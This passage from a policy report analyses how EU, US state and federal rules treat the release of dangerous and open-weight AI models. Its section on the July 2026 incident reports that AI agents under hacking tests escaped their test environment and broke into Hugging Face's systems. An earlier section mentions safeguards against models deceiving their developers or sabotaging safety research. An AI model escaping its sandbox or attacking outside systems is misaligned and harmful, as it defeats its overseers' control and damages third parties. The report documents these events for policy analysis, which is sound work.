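A broad exemption would have mixed effects on release restraint. It would slightly reward restraint, because a developer that withheld a model could keep it in the laboratory with less supervision. But regulators would then have less power to check the security of weights that the developer had decided were too dangerous to publish, and theft of those weights would defeat the purpose of withholding them. The exemption would not protect a commercial developer that published its model's weights, because uploading them places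 the model on the market.

### Effects on releases in Europe

There is no well-known case of a developer withholding, delaying or altering a model in Europe because of Article 55. The clearest European exclusion came before Article 55 applied. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that withheld the image-processing versions from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main difficulty at the time was data protection.

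The Llama exclusion also shows that a regional restriction can do little to keep published weights out of a region. The licence denied Europeans permission to use the models, but they could still obtain copies because the files were public elsewhere. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market and a company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company becomes responsible as the model's provider. The exclusion can therefore move the legal duties to a business that knows much less about the model.

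Anthropic's handling of Mythos is more like restraint, but it is poor evidence that the Act makes developers withhold models, for the same reasons it is poor evidence for the Seoul pledge. Anthropic also kept the model from the general public everywhere, not just in Europe, before the Commission could enforce Article 55. It offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe.

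In its guidelines, the Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally during training so that they can comply and reach the market on time. This cooperation could still lead to restraint, for example if officials persuaded a developer to add a safeguard or host a model instead of publishing it. The public might never find out, because the Commission must keep business secrets confidential and a developer has little reason to announce that a regulator changed its plans.

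## Do US state laws forbid dangerous releases or only require disclosure?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. They can make a dangerous release illegal, but only when it breaks a promise in the developer's own safety framework. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that forbade developers to release models with unreasonable risks. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the other in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace it, and the replacement contains no such ban.

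### California's vetoed ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which state senator Scott Wiener wrote, prohibited developers from offering a model to the public, or using it for anything other than training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train.

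The ban would have applied to published weights as well as hosted models. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that planned to publish its weights could therefore hardly have relied on tests of the model with its safeguards intact.

The bill did not define "unreasonable". The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's Attorney General could then have challenged that judgement in court. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the bill is high on obligation and delegation and low on precision, much like Article 55 of the EU AI Act. But SB 1047 would have explicitly banned developers from releasing a sufficiently dangerous model, while whether Article 55 does so is open to interpretation.

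If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The court could also order the developer to stop, which matters more than a fine when weights are being released. However, the developer could file its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after release, so the Attorney General might have needed a tip from an employee to act in time.

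When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. This is nearly the reverse of a competitor clause, because a company that fell behind its more careful rivals would have weakened its defence. The comparison would have helped little, though, if all the companies had relaxed their protocols together. The bill would also have created a nine-member board to approve yearly changes to the computing threshold, a job similar to the one the NIH's advisory committee did for recombinant DNA.

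In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's coverage. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

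The point about small models is a good one, but it supports extending the ban at least as much as dropping it. The law Newsom signed a year later also starts at $10^{26}$ operations, so the threshold cannot explain why the ban disappeared. Industry pressure probably explains more. OpenAI and other large companies had fought SB 1047 hard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

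### New York's ban and its replacement

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, had a shorter ban, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included letting others modify or copy the model, so the ban covered publishing weights. The Act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, whereas the EU's threshold can miss such models. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to block a deployment.

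The ban might have been hard to apply to published weights because it counted harm inflicted by other people only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. No court will now rule on the question, but a developer could have argued that no particular attack was a probable result of publishing weights. The state could have replied that users routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and that keeping the weights private was an obvious security measure.

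Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 under an agreement that legislators would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes this procedure, called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators replaced the bill's whole text with California's law, and then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores.

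In her signing memorandum, Hochul said the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is vague. Legislators removed the ban, though they could have made it more specific by naming the tests that a model must pass or by letting an agency set thresholds.

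Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. The original Act was due to take effect around 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the one remaining outright prohibition on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and failing to file one costs $1,000 a day. A developer that has filed and paid can deploy a model, however dangerous,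 without breaking this rule.

| Bill or law | Status | Rule on dangerous releases | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
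| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow your own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | Follow your own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | Follow your own framework, with yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How California's SB 53 works

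After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Analysts for the California Legislature described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature says that the bill aims to increase transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. SB 1047 would have made such care a legal duty.

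SB 53 applies to developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to:

- publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
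- publish a report by the time they deploy a new model, summarising its catastrophic risks and any outside evaluation;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow the framework.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for such risks, how it reduces the risks and considers them when deciding whether to deploy, and how it secures unreleased weights. But the law sets no maximum risk, so a company might cover every required topic by promising only to weigh each case carefully.

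SB 53 can act as a ban because it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. If a covered company's framework included Meta's 2025 rule against releasing dangerous models, publishing such a model's weights would break California law. The Seoul pledge did not make companies' promises legally binding.

The company can also delete the rule from its framework. SB 53 requires no advance notice or approval, and it seems to let a company amend its framework on Monday, publish the weights on Tuesday and post its justification three weeks later. The report on the new model would be due by Tuesday and might reveal the change, but people could already be downloading the weights by then. SB 53 also doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing, because the company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

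Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. Since a large developer earns more than $500 million a year, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue, while the EU can fine a developer 3%. A court might find several violations in one release, but a company could still treat the penalty as a modest price, as the parents in Haifa treated their fine. The section does not provide for court orders to block a release.

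### Why a stricter plan carries more legal risk

Suppose two large developers train equally dangerous models that both pass a certain hacking test. One developer has promised not to deploy any such model until outside experts approve its safeguards. The other has promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both deploy without outside approval, the first breaks California law by breaking its promise, but the second probably doesn't break the law.

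The exposure also grows with the number of promises. Suppose a company's framework has 40 specific commitments, and each year it has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking any given one. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach that year is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. A rival with ten vague commitments, each with a 1% chance of a breach, has about a 10% chance. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to make fewer commitments.

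SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A vague protocol would have been a violation in itself and poor evidence of reasonable care. SB 53 has no such requirement. New York's amended Act requires slightly more than SB 53, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

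The incentive may be fairly weak. A $1 million penalty is too small to deter a large company from making a promise it wants to make, although an official finding that it broke the law could do more damage. A company that weakens its framework must publicly justify the change. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, so they cannot be vague everywhere.

The evidence so far is consistent with the incentive but doesn't prove that companies are responding to it. The Future of Life Institute found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But competition would have pushed them to do the same, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its change. Stelling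 and colleagues had also found most frameworks vague in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Companies can avoid some of the legal exposure by writing a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. OpenAI has also written a compliance document for the state laws. Keeping the documents separate lets a company announce an ambitious goal without making every sentence of it a legal duty, but the promises most relevant to release restraint may end up in the document that the state can't enforce. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 when it rewrote the voluntary policy. If the commitment appeared only in that policy, SB 53 did not require the company to justify removing it.

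SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that advertised a strict voluntary policy and secretly ignored it could therefore face a penalty, unless its statements were reasonable and in good faith. Openly abandoning the policy would not break this rule, because it would mislead nobody.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

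Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had deployed the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

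OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

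Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

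The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If a developer can explain an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces the release, the promise can do little to delay that release. OpenAI's reading may still be correct, and outsiders can't determine how autonomous the model is without better tests. Under SB 53, unlike the Seoul pledge, a judge can decide such disputes, but only if the Attorney General sues. The law's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI from a claim that it misled the public, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

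OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. It could then have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

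### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off for the test. AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, though KQED reports that SB 53 did not require it to.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days, but the definition is narrow because most of its categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, except during tests designed to provoke that behaviour. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have covered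 any incident in which a model acted on its own initiative and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July incident might well have qualified, in which case OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

In July Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, and that he had worked with the governor on a "meaningful" bill that the governor would sign. By September he was calling the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

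A ban on dangerous releases would not have prevented the incident either, because no one had released the most capable of these models. The incident exposed a different weakness in laws about release, which is that a developer can withhold a model from the public and still endanger outsiders while testing it. SB 53 does cover some internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from the models its own staff use. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months, but the state learns only what the developer itself concludes.

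On 21 August OpenAI asked California to toughen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, The Next Web reports.

The request may have been partly self-interested. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could protect established companies by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb the cost of compliance. The company's new proposal, made in the last days of the legislative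 session, would have extended monitoring and security duties but did not include a ban on dangerous releases.

### Enforcement through older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 15 November.

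The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public by claiming to run such tests under strict control. The state still has to prove these claims.

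Under SB 53, the state would need to show that OpenAI had failed to report something, misled people or departed from its own framework. Nuisance law does not depend on what a company has promised, and it allows a court to order changes as well as impose a cost. The same approach might work against a developer about to publish dangerous weights, but the state would have to persuade a judge that harm was coming, without a statute that defines which models are too dangerous. The OpenAI suit is easier because the break-in has already happened.

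### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's design and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must have a framework and an auditor from 1 January 2028.

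The audit rules in the Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are more specific than those in the White House Accord, which leaves "independent" undefined. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

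Such an audit could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because someone outside OpenAI would have examined the evidence about autonomy and judged whether the company had followed its framework. But the audit would probably have come months after the release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also points out that an auditor checks a developer against its own standards. If the framework is weak, a clean report is little evidence that the model was safe to publish. Audits also make breaches easier to find, which gives developers more reason to promise less.

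Illinois, like New York, forbids deploying a model without a current disclosure statement, but it does not forbid deploying one because it is dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 survey of such state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers three states, California, New York and Illinois.

Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. For open weights, a single state's law could have been enough to set that standard. The original RAISE Act applied to any frontier model deployed even partly in New York, and people there can download any file posted on a public website. A developer with business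 in New York would therefore have risked a lawsuit by publishing a dangerous model's weights anywhere in the country.

The current laws cover fewer developers than that comparison suggests. The EU would presume that the imagined model with 400 billion weights carries systemic risk, but at $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ training operations it falls below the threshold of $10^{26}$ in all three states unless later training takes it past that figure. A developer above the threshold but with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report on each new model and avoid misleading statements about its risks. It does not need a safety framework, so the state has no promises to enforce against it. Under these laws, a small laboratory with rich backers could publish the weights of a frontier model as long as it posted the report and was honest about the danger.

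## What do the open-source exemptions exempt?

Federal policies give open-weight models the widest exemptions. An export rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights, and the White House's review of new models, set up in August 2026, covers only closed ones. The EU AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. California and New York have no open-source exemption, and their light duties for small laboratories depend on revenue, not on whether the weights are public.

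### What the EU lifts and what it keeps

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to produce four kinds of document. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If a developer releases its model openly and the model carries no systemic risk, the Act lifts three of these duties:

- to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, including how the developer tested the model and what it found;
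- to give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- to appoint the representative.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about either. The developer must also cooperate with the authorities. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 53* still contains the original exemption, although legislators had amended other parts of the Act by then.

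None of the three duties that the exemption lifts would make a developer hold a model back. The Act's safety duties, in Article 55, apply only to models with systemic risk, and those models can't use the exemption. The exemption affects release restraint mainly by leaving officials with less information. The Act's drafters reasoned that a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. These show how the model is built, but officials can't learn from them which dangerous abilities the developer tested for or what the results were. Those results would help the Commission decide which models below the computing threshold to designate as carrying systemic risk.

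Article 2(12) contains a broader exemption, but only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. It exempts openly licensed systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by its transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. It does not exempt general-purpose models from Articles 53 to 55.

### What counts as an open licence

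To qualify for the model exemption, a developer has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If the licence leaves out any of these rights, the exemption is lost. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- a requirement for extra permission once a user's own service passes a certain size;
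- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The licence may require users to credit the developer or to release modified versions on the same terms. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, so a model can count as "open-source" under the Act without being fully open.

The developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The guidelines count it as charging if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on a developer website that carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the developer uses the data only for security and makes no money from it. The developer can still sell optional services, including premium versions with advanced features. A company can therefore publish a model's weights, sell hosted access to the same model and keep the exemption.

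Two provisions leave some room for caution. A developer may verify users before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But everyone who passes the check must be free to redistribute the model, so the developer can't control who eventually has a copy. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms. The safety paragraph is more specific, so a licence that forbids weapons development probably qualifies. The developer could sue a user who broke that term, but the term wouldn't stop anyone from running the model.

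### Three models under the Act

Suppose a company in Toronto publishes a language model with 8 billion weights that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses Apache 2.0, a common licence that permits almost anything. By the Commission's formula, training took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. This is above the general-purpose threshold of $10^{23}$ and about 7% of the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$. The company needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but no technical documentation and no representative in Europe. With a model one-tenth the size and the same training text, it would fall below $10^{23}$ and would normally have no duties under these articles, so it would not need the exemption.

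Now suppose the company releases the same 8-billion-weight model under a licence that requires any business with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence has a similar term. The term affects only a handful of giant companies, but limits of this kind disqualify a licence under the guidelines. The company therefore has all the duties in Articles 53 and 54, even though the model's files are just as easy to download and no more or less dangerous than before.

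The third case is the imagined model with 400 billion weights and $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ training operations. Even if its developer publishes it under Apache 2.0, the exemption does not apply, because the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer must do all the paperwork and also assess and mitigate the model's risks under Article 55.

| Duty | Small model, open licence | Small model, restricted licence | Large model, open licence |
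|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for officials | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Systemic risk duties in Article 55 | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply |

A model's classification can change in either direction. If the large model's developer persuaded the Commission that the model was not among the most advanced, the developer would no longer be subject to Article 55 and would regain the open-source exemption. The Commission could also designate the 8-billion-weight model as one of the most advanced because of its abilities. Its developer would then lose the exemption and take on the safety duties, but people might already have been downloading the weights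 for months.

### State laws without an exemption

California's vetoed SB 1047 had no open-source exemption and instead dealt with published weights in its definitions. For example, the bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but it defined a full shutdown to include only copies the developer controlled. Without that limit, a developer could hardly have published a covered model's weights lawfully, because it could not shut down other people's copies. The bill also reserved one of the nine seats on its supervisory board for a member of the open-source community.

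The bill was stricter about modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Below that level, the modified copy would still have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty of care extended to derivatives. If someone removed the safeguards for a few hundred dollars, the original developer would therefore have been answerable for making that possible. The rule applied equally to every developer, but it would have been much harder on those that published weights, because a company that only hosts its model can control how customers fine-tune it.

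SB 53 has no open-source exemption either. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Posting weights on a public website clearly fits that definition, so the developer has the same duties as it would for a hosted launch.

The word "unreleased" in SB 53 does accommodate open models. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so after publishing a model's weights, the developer no longer has to plan for protecting them from theft. This is sensible, because anyone can download published weights. But the law does not require the developer to show that publication was safe before it gives up that protection.

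People who alter a published model usually have no duties under SB 53, because fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to qualify as a frontier developer.

New York's original RAISE Act had no open-source exemption, and the amended Act did not add one. The original Act required large developers to report the theft or "inadvertent release" of a model's weights if there was evidence that this had increased the risk of critical harm. Deliberately publishing the weights did not count as such an incident, but the Act's ban on unreasonably risky deployment still applied. The original Act exempted universities when they did academic research, whether or not they published their models.

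### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the first US rule to place export controls on model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions for close allies. The rule did not control published weights, however capable the model was. A developer could therefore have posted its weights online for anyone to download without the licence it would have needed to send them privately to a customer in Brazil.

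The department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This worked as a competitor clause, because each time somebody published a stronger open-weight model, more closed models could have become exempt.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Published weights are still outside export controls because US export regulations have long had a more general exclusion, which covers most technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An open-weight model with a user limit like Llama's would probably qualify, though the same limit makes a developer ineligible for the exemption in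 Europe.

If Anthropic had already published the weights of Mythos and Fable, this exclusion would also have been an obstacle to the government's June 2026 directive.

### The White House review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a way for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a review period before release. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026)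 points out that the order does not require developers to get a licence or the government's approval.

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which federal agencies had to design by 1 August (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). Officials showed it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. The public knows about it from people at those meetings.

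According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy separately told Politico that the review would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

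The exclusion spares a developer the delay and conditions of the review, but it doesn't lift a legal duty, since the review is voluntary. During those 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's own employees would have limited access. Some developers of open models may see their exclusion as a disadvantage. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

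The reported definition is also hard to apply before release, when nobody outside the company has any new model's weights. Officials would have to rely on the developer's stated plans. A developer might offer hosted access first and publish the weights six months later, as companies have done with earlier models. The leaked details do not settle whether such a model would count as closed.

The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration wanted to encourage American companies to build open models that compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. The framework would also have been poorly suited to reviewing Chinese models, because it depends on developers voluntarily cooperating with the US government,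 as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes.

The exclusion may be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the meeting on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American reports, adds that a leap in an open model's capabilities could lead to a review. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report in *Wired* that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Officials could do this without removing the disclaimer, because it protects models only after their release. Developers would give the government access before release, and the framework would no longer apply afterwards.

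No one has publicly confirmed that the White House made the change, so the exclusion probably still stands. Outsiders can't check the wording because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers had not been invited to the preview. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open weights, did attend.

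The table compares these instruments. An exemption "ends" when an openly published model becomes subject to the same duty as a closed one.

| Instrument | Duty | Treatment of open-weight models | Where the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, EU representative | Exempt if the licence is open, the model is free, and the weights and basic information are public | At systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations or designated by the Commission |
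| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Copyright policy and training summary | Same as closed models | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Same as closed models | No exemption |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut the model down | Ban applies; shutdown covers only copies the developer controls | No exemption from the ban; no shutdown duty for outside copies |
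| California SB 53 | Report on each new model; for large developers, follow a framework and cover the security of unreleased weights | Same as closed models, but the security duty stops at publication | No general exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, original (replaced) | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Same as closed models | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Follow a published framework | Same as closed models | No exemption |
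| January 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Licence to export weights of models at or above $10^{26}$ operations | Published weights uncontrolled | No end point |
| August 2026 White House framework | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Reportedly excluded | No known end point; officials have considered frontier-level capability |

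## Do open-source exemptions weaken release restraint?

Neither the EU's exemption nor the White House's exclusion frees a developer from a legal duty to withhold a dangerous model. The EU lifts only paperwork, and the White House review is voluntary. Exemptions could still weaken restraint indirectly, by giving legal form to the rival norm that developers should publish their weights. The argument has four steps:

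1. Lawmakers who exempt open models are declaring that openness is a public good.
2. The exemption makes publishing weights cheaper relative to hosting the model.
3. Companies that gain from the exemption organise to defend it.
4. A developer with a dangerous model therefore has more to gain from publishing it and less disapproval to fear.

### Openness as official policy

Governments have endorsed openness. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration in favour of developing open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration did not distinguish the most advanced models from others.

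In the United States, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans' office. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for poor safeguards and for threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would then compare those models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but not on safety. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for AI models but exempt fully open-source ones, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*. That bill went to a House committee in March 2026 with sponsors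 from both parties.

An exemption for open models is weaker evidence of a norm favoring open release than a bill that promotes them. Many laws spare small businesses some paperwork without implying that businesses ought to stay small, and the EU's exemption may similarly reduce a burden without endorsing open release. The Evans bill, by contrast, would require officials to treat low use of American open models as a problem to solve.

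### The cost of a 30-day review

The effect on costs is clearest in the White House framework. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their launch dates should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that publishes its weights immediately can ignore this advice.

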